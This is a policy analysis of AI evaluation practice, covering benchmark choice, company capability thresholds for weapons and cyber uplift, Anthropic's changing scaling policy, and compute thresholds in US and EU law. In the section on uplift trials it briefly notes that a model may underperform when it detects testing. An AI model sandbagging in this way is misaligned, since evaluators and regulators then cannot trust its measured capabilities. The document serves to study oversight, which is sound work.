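The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any of these settings. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. A report that says only that a model "solved 68% of cybersecurity tasks" therefore omits the main reason for the score, which is the benchmark used.

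Seah and colleagues' detailed results show that Model E got worse as temperature rose, but their summary of key findings names Model F. A tester who relied only on the summary would adjust the wrong model. The finding also may not extend to other models or tasks, since South Korea varied the temperature of a different model from 0 to 1 in a separate test on fraud and data leaks and found no significant effect.

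The number of attempts affects both what a score means and how certain it is. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same for 39. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score is 30%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 97% (1 − 0.7^10). The average suits a company that needs dependable work, while the chance of at least one success is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to state which measure it uses.

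Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to these two models, but the same limit could hold back stronger ones, according to the exercise's report. A later committee that adopted "2.5 million tokens" as sufficient would be relying on a result for two models from 2025.

A benchmark's faults carry over to the institutes that reuse it. In one Intercode task, the agent had instructions to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this error. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. These tasks were still solvable, so a stronger model might have worked around the problems. But an evaluator who counts such failures as a lack of ability will underestimate how dangerous the model is.

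### What the shared tools and guidance ask for

The institutes spread their methods through software as well as reports. In the pilot they used Inspect, the British institute's testing program, and Moonshot, its Singaporean counterpart. The cybersecurity tests used an American version of Cybench, although the US is not among the listed participants.

A test in Inspect consists of a set of questions, a procedure for getting answers and a scoring rule. The program keeps logs that another tester can examine, and the pilot's teams used such logs to find their errors. But Inspect does not require testers to state what a test is for or why its questions measure that, so a tester can run a ready-made benchmark correctly without knowing either.

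NIST's AI 800 series is meant to help with this. The draft of AI 800-2, open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists its aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility.

The next document, AI 800-3, covers statistics and distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its expected accuracy on a wider range of similar questions. NIST demonstrates the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. A tester who uses it has to decide which accuracy to report, and neither is evidence that the questions suit the test's purpose.

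The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), built on AI 800-2 in its own guidance for outside evaluators. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an evaluator should do the following before running a test:

- state why the test is taking place
- define what it measures and what it leaves out
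- explain why the chosen tasks and metrics fit that definition
- discuss the benchmark's limits as a measure of the property in question

The evaluator's report should refer back to these objectives. If testers follow this advice, anyone who borrows a test will also receive much of its justification. But the guidance has no legal force. According to the guidance, the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models goes further and requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

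Some of the advice addresses problems that arose in the exercises. Evaluators should keep full logs, record every change to a prompt and check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample. But NAAIMES sets no minimum level of agreement, and a random sample may contain too few bad answers to show how often the grader misses them. A sample of 100 answers from the second Japanese model would include only seven or eight unacceptable ones. The evaluator would do better to collect more unacceptable answers and report how many the grader missed.

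The guidance also recommends refining prompts on 70–80% of a benchmark's questions and keeping the rest for the final score. Cybench has 40 tasks, so that would leave 8 to 12 for the final score, and solving one more task would raise it by roughly 10 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and considers the number of questions more important. An evaluator who copies the figures could easily leave out that qualification.

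AI companies have also taken up the multilingual work. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by their association, the Frontier Model Forum, cites the exercise. The exercise had no category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the Forum acknowledges that the link between cultural weaknesses in models and these dangers needs more study.

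### New names and what the institutes tested

The British and American institutes changed their names during this period. In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the government announced that the institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department gave it a remit to work with industry, test for national security risks and oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

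The network followed in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator. NIST (2026) reports that the preliminary consensus from the meeting reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft of AI 800-2, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

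The new names did not obviously change the joint tests. The 2024 pilot, run by institutes with "Safety" in their names, tested maths, reading and general knowledge. The joint work included cybersecurity before Britain adopted "Security", since Korea AISI lists Cybench among the benchmarks of the second exercise, and Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) appeared four days before the British announcement. The US did not take part in the second exercise, months before its institute became CAISI.

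Tests of safeguards also continued after the renamings. In January 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes, which still had "Safety" in their names, published a joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data while doing office and customer service work (Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026)).

Some older work now appears under the network's new name. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) is dated February 2025, but since an update in June 2026 it has credited the multilingual exercise to the network under a name adopted ten months after the original date. The exercise's prompts and results are the same, but a reader who searches for the work of the "AI Safety Institutes" may miss it.

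The change is clearer in the guidance. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the American institute, under its old name, was drafting AI 800-1, on how developers should manage the risk of deliberate misuse of their models. AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 are about measurement. The network's 2026 guidance mostly covers tests of ability and presents them as a way to support trusted adoption of AI. It excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and leaves most of the detail on agents to other documents.

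This has a practical reason, since new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests of ability, and NAAIMES may cover the other kinds later. For now, the guidance prepares evaluators well to repeat the 2024 maths test but helps them much less with testing refusals and agents, as the institutes did in 2025.

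## Dangerous capabilities: company thresholds become law

Leading AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and most have published capability thresholds at which they promise to add stronger safeguards. The first thresholds appeared in a voluntary company policy in 2023. A European code of practice and laws in California and New York now draw on the same idea but leave developers to choose their own thresholds.

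### Safety levels from the laboratory

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company would state in advance how dangerous a model it could handle with its existing protections, and would not move on to more dangerous models until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

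Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. In both systems, the required protection increases with the danger. Staff at biosafety level 1 handle microbes that rarely harm healthy adults and mostly need good hygiene, while researchers who study viruses such as Ebola at level 4 work in sealed suits or through sealed cabinets. ASL-2 covered Anthropic's models of the time, and ASL-3 called for stronger protection against misuse and theft.

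Other parts of the laboratory system were harder to copy. Biologists often know from outbreaks and accidents how a microbe spreads and how often it kills, while an AI developer has to find out what each new model can do. Public agencies publish the biosafety levels, but Anthropic wrote its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) itself. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it found safeguards hard to specify for models several generations away.

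An ASL originally referred to both a model and its safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to the safeguards, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The newer meaning is closer to laboratory practice, where biosafety levels describe containment and a separate scale of risk groups describes the microbes. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using ASLs to plan for future models because it had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

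### From a company's promise to state law

The table shows how the idea appears in the main texts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the European and Californian wording, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Seoul commitments.

| Text | What it asks for | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | A statement of when it would be too dangerous to continue | Developer |
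| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Developer |
| UK guidance, October 2023 | Risk thresholds fixed in advance, under the heading "responsible capability scaling" | Developer |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" | Developer |
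| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Risk tiers that "are measurable" | Developer, within rules on their form |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | A published framework that covers "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" | Developer; the law defines catastrophic harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | A published framework for catastrophic risks | Developer; the law defines catastrophic harm |

The British government wrote its guidance for the AI summit at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies made the commitments, and four more joined later. According to METR, twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI on devices.

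Unlike the earlier texts, the EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. Anthropic had once promised something similar, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped the promise in March 2025, saying that thresholds do not naturally form discrete levels. The final Code came out that July with its own version of the rule.

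The two state laws cover developers partly according to how much computing power they use for training. According to Anterola and colleagues, the laws define the catastrophic risk to prevent as that of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But the developer decides which abilities could lead to such harm and how to recognise them.

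SB 53 also makes a developer's own promises enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and argued that it would formalise what many companies already did.

Such fines also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, and another promises to take appropriate measures. A regulator could show that the first developer had broken its promise, but would struggle to show that the second had.

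### Help for a novice who wants a biological weapon

Most of the policies have a threshold for helping people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. The table compares four companies' wording, as quoted by METR, with Anthropic's wording of February 2026.

| Policy | Who gets help | With what | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |
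| OpenAI, version 2 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Causing additional harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | Developing and delivering a known weapon | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Same as version 2.2 | Chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None |

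The policies describe similar people, but Google DeepMind defines them by resources and the others by skill. A rich group without a scientist might therefore be covered by every policy except Google DeepMind's. The companies also use the same level names differently. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI does so only if the model can help an expert develop a dangerous new weapon or can do all the technical work itself, so a regulator who counted "Critical" models across companies would be combining different dangers.

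The baseline can change the result even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 1 in 1,000 with the tools of 2021, 3 in 1,000 with AI models already on the market and 4 in 1,000 with a new model. The new model quadruples the chance relative to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but raises it by only a third relative to the models already on the market.

Companies give only brief reasons for where they set their thresholds. Anthropic gives its most specific reason in its May 2025 change log. For this threshold, the company is concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak that works on every question is more likely to cause than theft of the model. That helps explain its reliance on filters. OpenAI's reason is that such abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Google DeepMind looks for the smallest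 set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

None of these reasons explains why a science degree marks the boundary or how much help is "significant". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds and was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The company keeps a more detailed list of worrying abilities but shares it only with selected organisations. This secrecy is understandable, since the list would interest attackers, but it prevents most outsiders from checking the threshold.

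### Testing the novice threshold

Companies cannot ethically test the threshold by asking novices to make weapons, so they rely on proxies. Anterola and colleagues collected the published results. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had teams plan attacks with and without the language models of the time, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. Newer models do much better on written tests. On one virology test, experts score about 22% and the best models about 52%. But a person who can get correct answers from a model may still fail in a laboratory.

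Anthropic has also run uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues caution that both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

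One way to estimate the chance of a successful attack is to treat it as a chain of stages that must all succeed, and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of succeeding at each of two laboratory stages. The overall chance is 1 in 20,000 (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01). An AI model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 100% doubles the overall chance to 1 in 10,000. A model that instead raises the chance of success at each laboratory stage to 10% makes the overall chance 1 in 200, which is a hundred times higher than without the model.

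Both models would exceed a limit of 2 on the overall chance, although one is 50 times as dangerous as the other. Once planning succeeds every time, better answers to planning questions do not increase the danger. Anterola and colleagues therefore want any common threshold to depend on the stages that now hold attackers back, which involve physical materials and practical skill. They warn that laboratory automation and specialised design tools are already weakening those barriers.

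Companies have had to act without knowing for certain whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold despite lacking "definitive evidence" that it had. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the corresponding level.

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a precautionary decision gave them little reason to.

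The legal provisions on thresholds do not provide a better test. SB 53's 50-person threshold is also far below the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that Anterola and colleagues consider representative of the company thresholds. A developer that reused its old threshold to comply with the law could miss smaller attacks that the law covers.

### What comparisons of the policies found

METR compared twelve policies by checking each for nine common elements and quoting the relevant passages. All but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether an element was present, not how good it was, so the Emirati company G42's threshold, that AI "could facilitate biological security threats", counts as much as a numerical one. METR had also originally proposed this type of policy,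 so its list partly reflects its own idea of what a policy should contain.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the same twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would get 54%.

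| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The combined scores are more useful because they show what companies could achieve by copying their competitors. Scores would improve most in governance, where a company can borrow arrangements such as internal audit from other industries, and least in risk analysis, which includes the choice of thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

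The scores are based on written promises, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly. The criteria also follow an earlier framework by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and others, so a score measures how closely a policy matches this group's view of good practice. A different group might weight the criteria differently.

Anterola and colleagues go beyond comparing policies and try to derive common minimum thresholds, which any company could make stricter. They argue that companies set their thresholds ad hoc with limited justification, and that a company with stricter rules is under pressure to match a competitor's weaker ones. They base the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on estimates of expected harm, and those for automated AI research on the pace of AI progress.

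For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. With the most advanced models on general release, they put the added harm at $67.9 billion a year. The low end of the range gives about $13.6 billion, still far above the $1 billion reference point they take from the state laws.

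That comparison is only rough, because the laws' $1 billion applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders, and the researchers acknowledge that several inputs are their own guesses. The threshold they propose is simpler than the calculation behind it: a model would cross it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once, within a set budget.

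Two models from April 2026 show what this would change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold. The company may still have taken precautions, and its separate framework for SB 53 does include capability tiers for cyberattacks, which the scaling policy doesn't mention.

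For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose no working threshold. Nobody has a test that covers the whole chain, that experts across the industry accept and that the best models haven't already mastered. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that there are no incident records to check an estimate against. The companies' wording about novices is similar enough to harmonise, but shared wording would not give them a way to measure the danger.

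The third danger is that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold was two years of progress in one, which is 12 months more than the trend. Progress at five times the trend for three months also gains 12 months, because a company makes 15 months of progress in three. Anterola and colleagues use this equivalence to propose the faster pace as a common threshold that fits Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording. The common threshold is weaker than Anthropic's, since a company that doubled its pace for a year would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the common one.

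### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The table draws on the new text and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research organisation.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to stop if risks became unacceptable | Promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
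| ASL-3 safeguards | Required at the relevant thresholds | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| Public reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

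Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic now argues that it cannot keep risks that low on its own. It says that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that some of the planned protections may be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". It also blames unclear test results and a political climate hostile to regulation.

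Williams and Freund thought at first that the change was mostly bad. Dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies may weaken their own policies in response. Anthropic would attract less attention by admitting to a high risk in a risk report and defending the release than by breaking a promise. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

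They became more positive on a closer reading, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0 widened this exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that it is better to admit such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but an openly weaker promise still protects the public less than a strong one that a company keeps.

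Their strongest criticism was that a company facing a collective problem should push for stronger regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. According to The Decoder, it had already supported transparency laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules that would let the government block unsafe models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of development.

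Anthropic has also slowed down when no rule clearly required it. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026) and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A company may therefore do more or less than it promised in writing. But outsiders could not have predicted this pause from the policy, and they cannot hold the company to it.

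### Thresholds that moved again

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The threshold for novices stayed the same, but the one for expert teams changed considerably. In version 3.0, it applied to models that could "significantly help" such teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this wording already covered many models. But it thought this reading missed the danger it had in mind, so it did not count the threshold as crossed.

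In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires much more of a model, which must now be able to replace a leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. It also lowers the minimum harm to a level comparable to that of COVID-19.

Anthropic (2026) says the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". That may be true, and the new wording is easier to test against. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company corrected a threshold or moved it because models had reached it. The July comparison by Anterola and colleagues still uses the wording that Anthropic replaced in May.

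The threshold for automated research also changed, and now covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company either observes or expects. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in an investor filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true because the new wording includes expected progress. An outside tester who examined only the released model would not have found that the threshold had been met.

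### Whether the laws changed too

Version 3 did not require any change to SB 53. The law's provision on frameworks, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but does not mention pausing. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to pause could therefore comply by explaining the change and following the new text.

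The EU Code is stricter on this point because companies that sign it must judge the remaining risk acceptable before they go ahead. The Code thus keeps part of the condition that Anthropic removed from its own policy, which had helped inspire the Code.

Anthropic had already separated its voluntary policy from its legal duties. It published its compliance framework for California on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). That framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear threats, which version 3.0 of the scaling policy leaves out. The scaling policy also uses "catastrophic risk" differently, to mean dangers such as threats to human existence, and expressly declines to adopt the statutory definition. A model that could help kill 60 people might therefore pose a catastrophic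 risk under California law but not under the scaling policy.

Companies have also begun to use legal terms in their own policies. METR (2025) has posted a comparison of two versions of a company framework that defines "systemic risk tiers", the EU Code's term. Lawmakers borrowed thresholds from companies, which may now be writing new ones to fit the law.

### Shared thresholds or a company's own

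The main argument for shared thresholds is that outsiders could check them. If all developers had to run the same cyberattack test, a regulator could compare the results, and a careful company would not lose customers for adding safeguards. Companies would also find it harder to revise thresholds for their own convenience. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell this from reasonable adaptation unless companies publish and explain their changes. Anthropic does publish a change log, but Williams and Freund found no explanation in version 3.0 for no longer covering nuclear and radiological weapons.

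Anthropic's early experience is the best argument for letting companies revise their own rules. Its 2023 policy required tests every three months, which led teams to rush, so it changed the interval to six. It wanted a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but found that its tests could not reliably establish one. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive online as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, after concluding that the level of ability it had chosen did not warrant them. If a law had copied these rules in 2023, every developer might still have to follow them.

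Williams and Freund likewise warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. But this mainly supports revisable thresholds, and it does not follow that the developer should revise them. An outside body could set a minimum and update it after hearing from companies, which could still set stricter thresholds. The body could begin with cyberattacks, where a repeatable test exists.

A shared threshold for models that help novices make biological weapons will take longer. Setting it requires trials that compare people doing practical laboratory work with and without a model, and enough participants for a clear result. Anthropic found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Unless researchers can run the trials faster, regulators will have to decide about each new model using results from an older one.

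## Training compute: a number that outlived the order that set it

Before a regulator can require tests for dangerous abilities, it has to decide which models need testing. American and European lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from later that year, use the same number. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25, a tenth as high.

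### Where the numbers came from

The part of the order that sets the threshold, printed in Federal Register (2023), gives no reason for choosing 10^26. That number applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the conditions for reporting, which the order required the Secretary to do and to update regularly. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, also without a stated reason.

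The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. This calculation relates the two thresholds but doesn't explain why a model becomes worth reporting at 10^26.

The order also used the same number as a stopgap for a different judgment, in its rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, a model counted as potentially useful for malicious cyber activity if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of that size.

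The preamble to the Act explains why European lawmakers used compute, but not why they set the threshold at 10^25 operations. As of the Act's entry into force, the preamble, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It calls for an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. According to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, officials said they had chosen the number to capture the most advanced models of the time, but they would not promise that it caught any particular one.

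| Text | Threshold | What it decides | Status of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10^26 | Which developers report to the government | Temporary; revoked in 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models | 10^23 | The same | Temporary; revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Which models the law presumes to pose systemic risk | Initial, to be adjusted |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 | Which models count as general-purpose | Indicative |
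| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Which developers the laws can cover | Part of state law |

Two state laws now contain a compute threshold that was meant to last only until the Commerce Department replaced it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor had requested. They advised lawmakers to start from the outcome they want and to make sure they can replace the metric as well as the number. It is hard to start from an outcome when the number comes from an order that gave no reason for it.

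### Counting the operations

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make its prediction for each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

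Llama 3.1, the model that three AI safety institutes tested in their 2024 pilot, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the European threshold and 38% of the American one. By this estimate, Meta crossed the European threshold after about 4 trillion tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to cross the American one.

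An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) explains how to count training compute. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a provider can estimate it from the model's design, as above, or from its use of hardware. For example, 16,000 chips averaging 400 trillion operations per second each would take about 69 days to train a model of this size. A provider can use each method to check the other, and a small error matters only for a model close to the threshold.

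The same guidelines use 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. By the formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches that number after about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that Commission experts looked at eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. The American threshold for biological models is also 10^23 operations, but the EU figure has nothing to do with biology.

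### The case for starting with compute

A developer can easily estimate roughly how much compute a model will use before training begins. The Act's preamble relies on this. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can tell in advance that its model will cross the threshold. The provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

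A developer would also find it hard to dispute a training compute figure. The institutes' scores for one model on one reading test ranged from 73 to 83 because they used different prompts, but the number of training operations doesn't depend on how a question is worded. It also stays the same if a model detects a test and underperforms.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rate compute as less accurate than benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities, but also less costly. They want it to set "a floor, not a ceiling". A model would go into the strictest tier that any indicator suggests, so high compute could move it into a stricter tier, but low compute could not exempt it from a tier that another indicator suggests. The European threshold is similar in that the Commission can also designate models below it.

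A compute threshold can work as a first filter even if it catches some harmless models, since they only undergo an unnecessary evaluation. Missing a dangerous model is worse because nobody may evaluate it at all. The filter therefore depends on the relation between compute and capability staying stable enough that models below the threshold remain less capable than those that worried lawmakers.

### More capability from the same count

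Developers have learned to get more from each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 and compared the results. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, well below the European threshold. But their largest experiments used 10^19 operations, a millionth of that threshold, and relied on fairly easy benchmarks, so the rate may differ for the most advanced models.

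Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to stay under the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists it among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations. Under the Act's preamble, the compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts toward the total. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 generated one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add about 8 × 10^23. The total would still be only 15% of the European threshold. The preamble does not specify whether the compute used to train the larger model counts as well.

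Much of the recent progress came after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

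This problem affects the European threshold less than it seems, because the Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold, although pretraining alone is below it. A developer that applies the formula only to pretraining would wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold.

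The threshold does not count computation at the time of use, and no regulator could know in advance how much of it every user will buy. Reasoning models use more of it because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer uses about a hundred times as much computation and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute is the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

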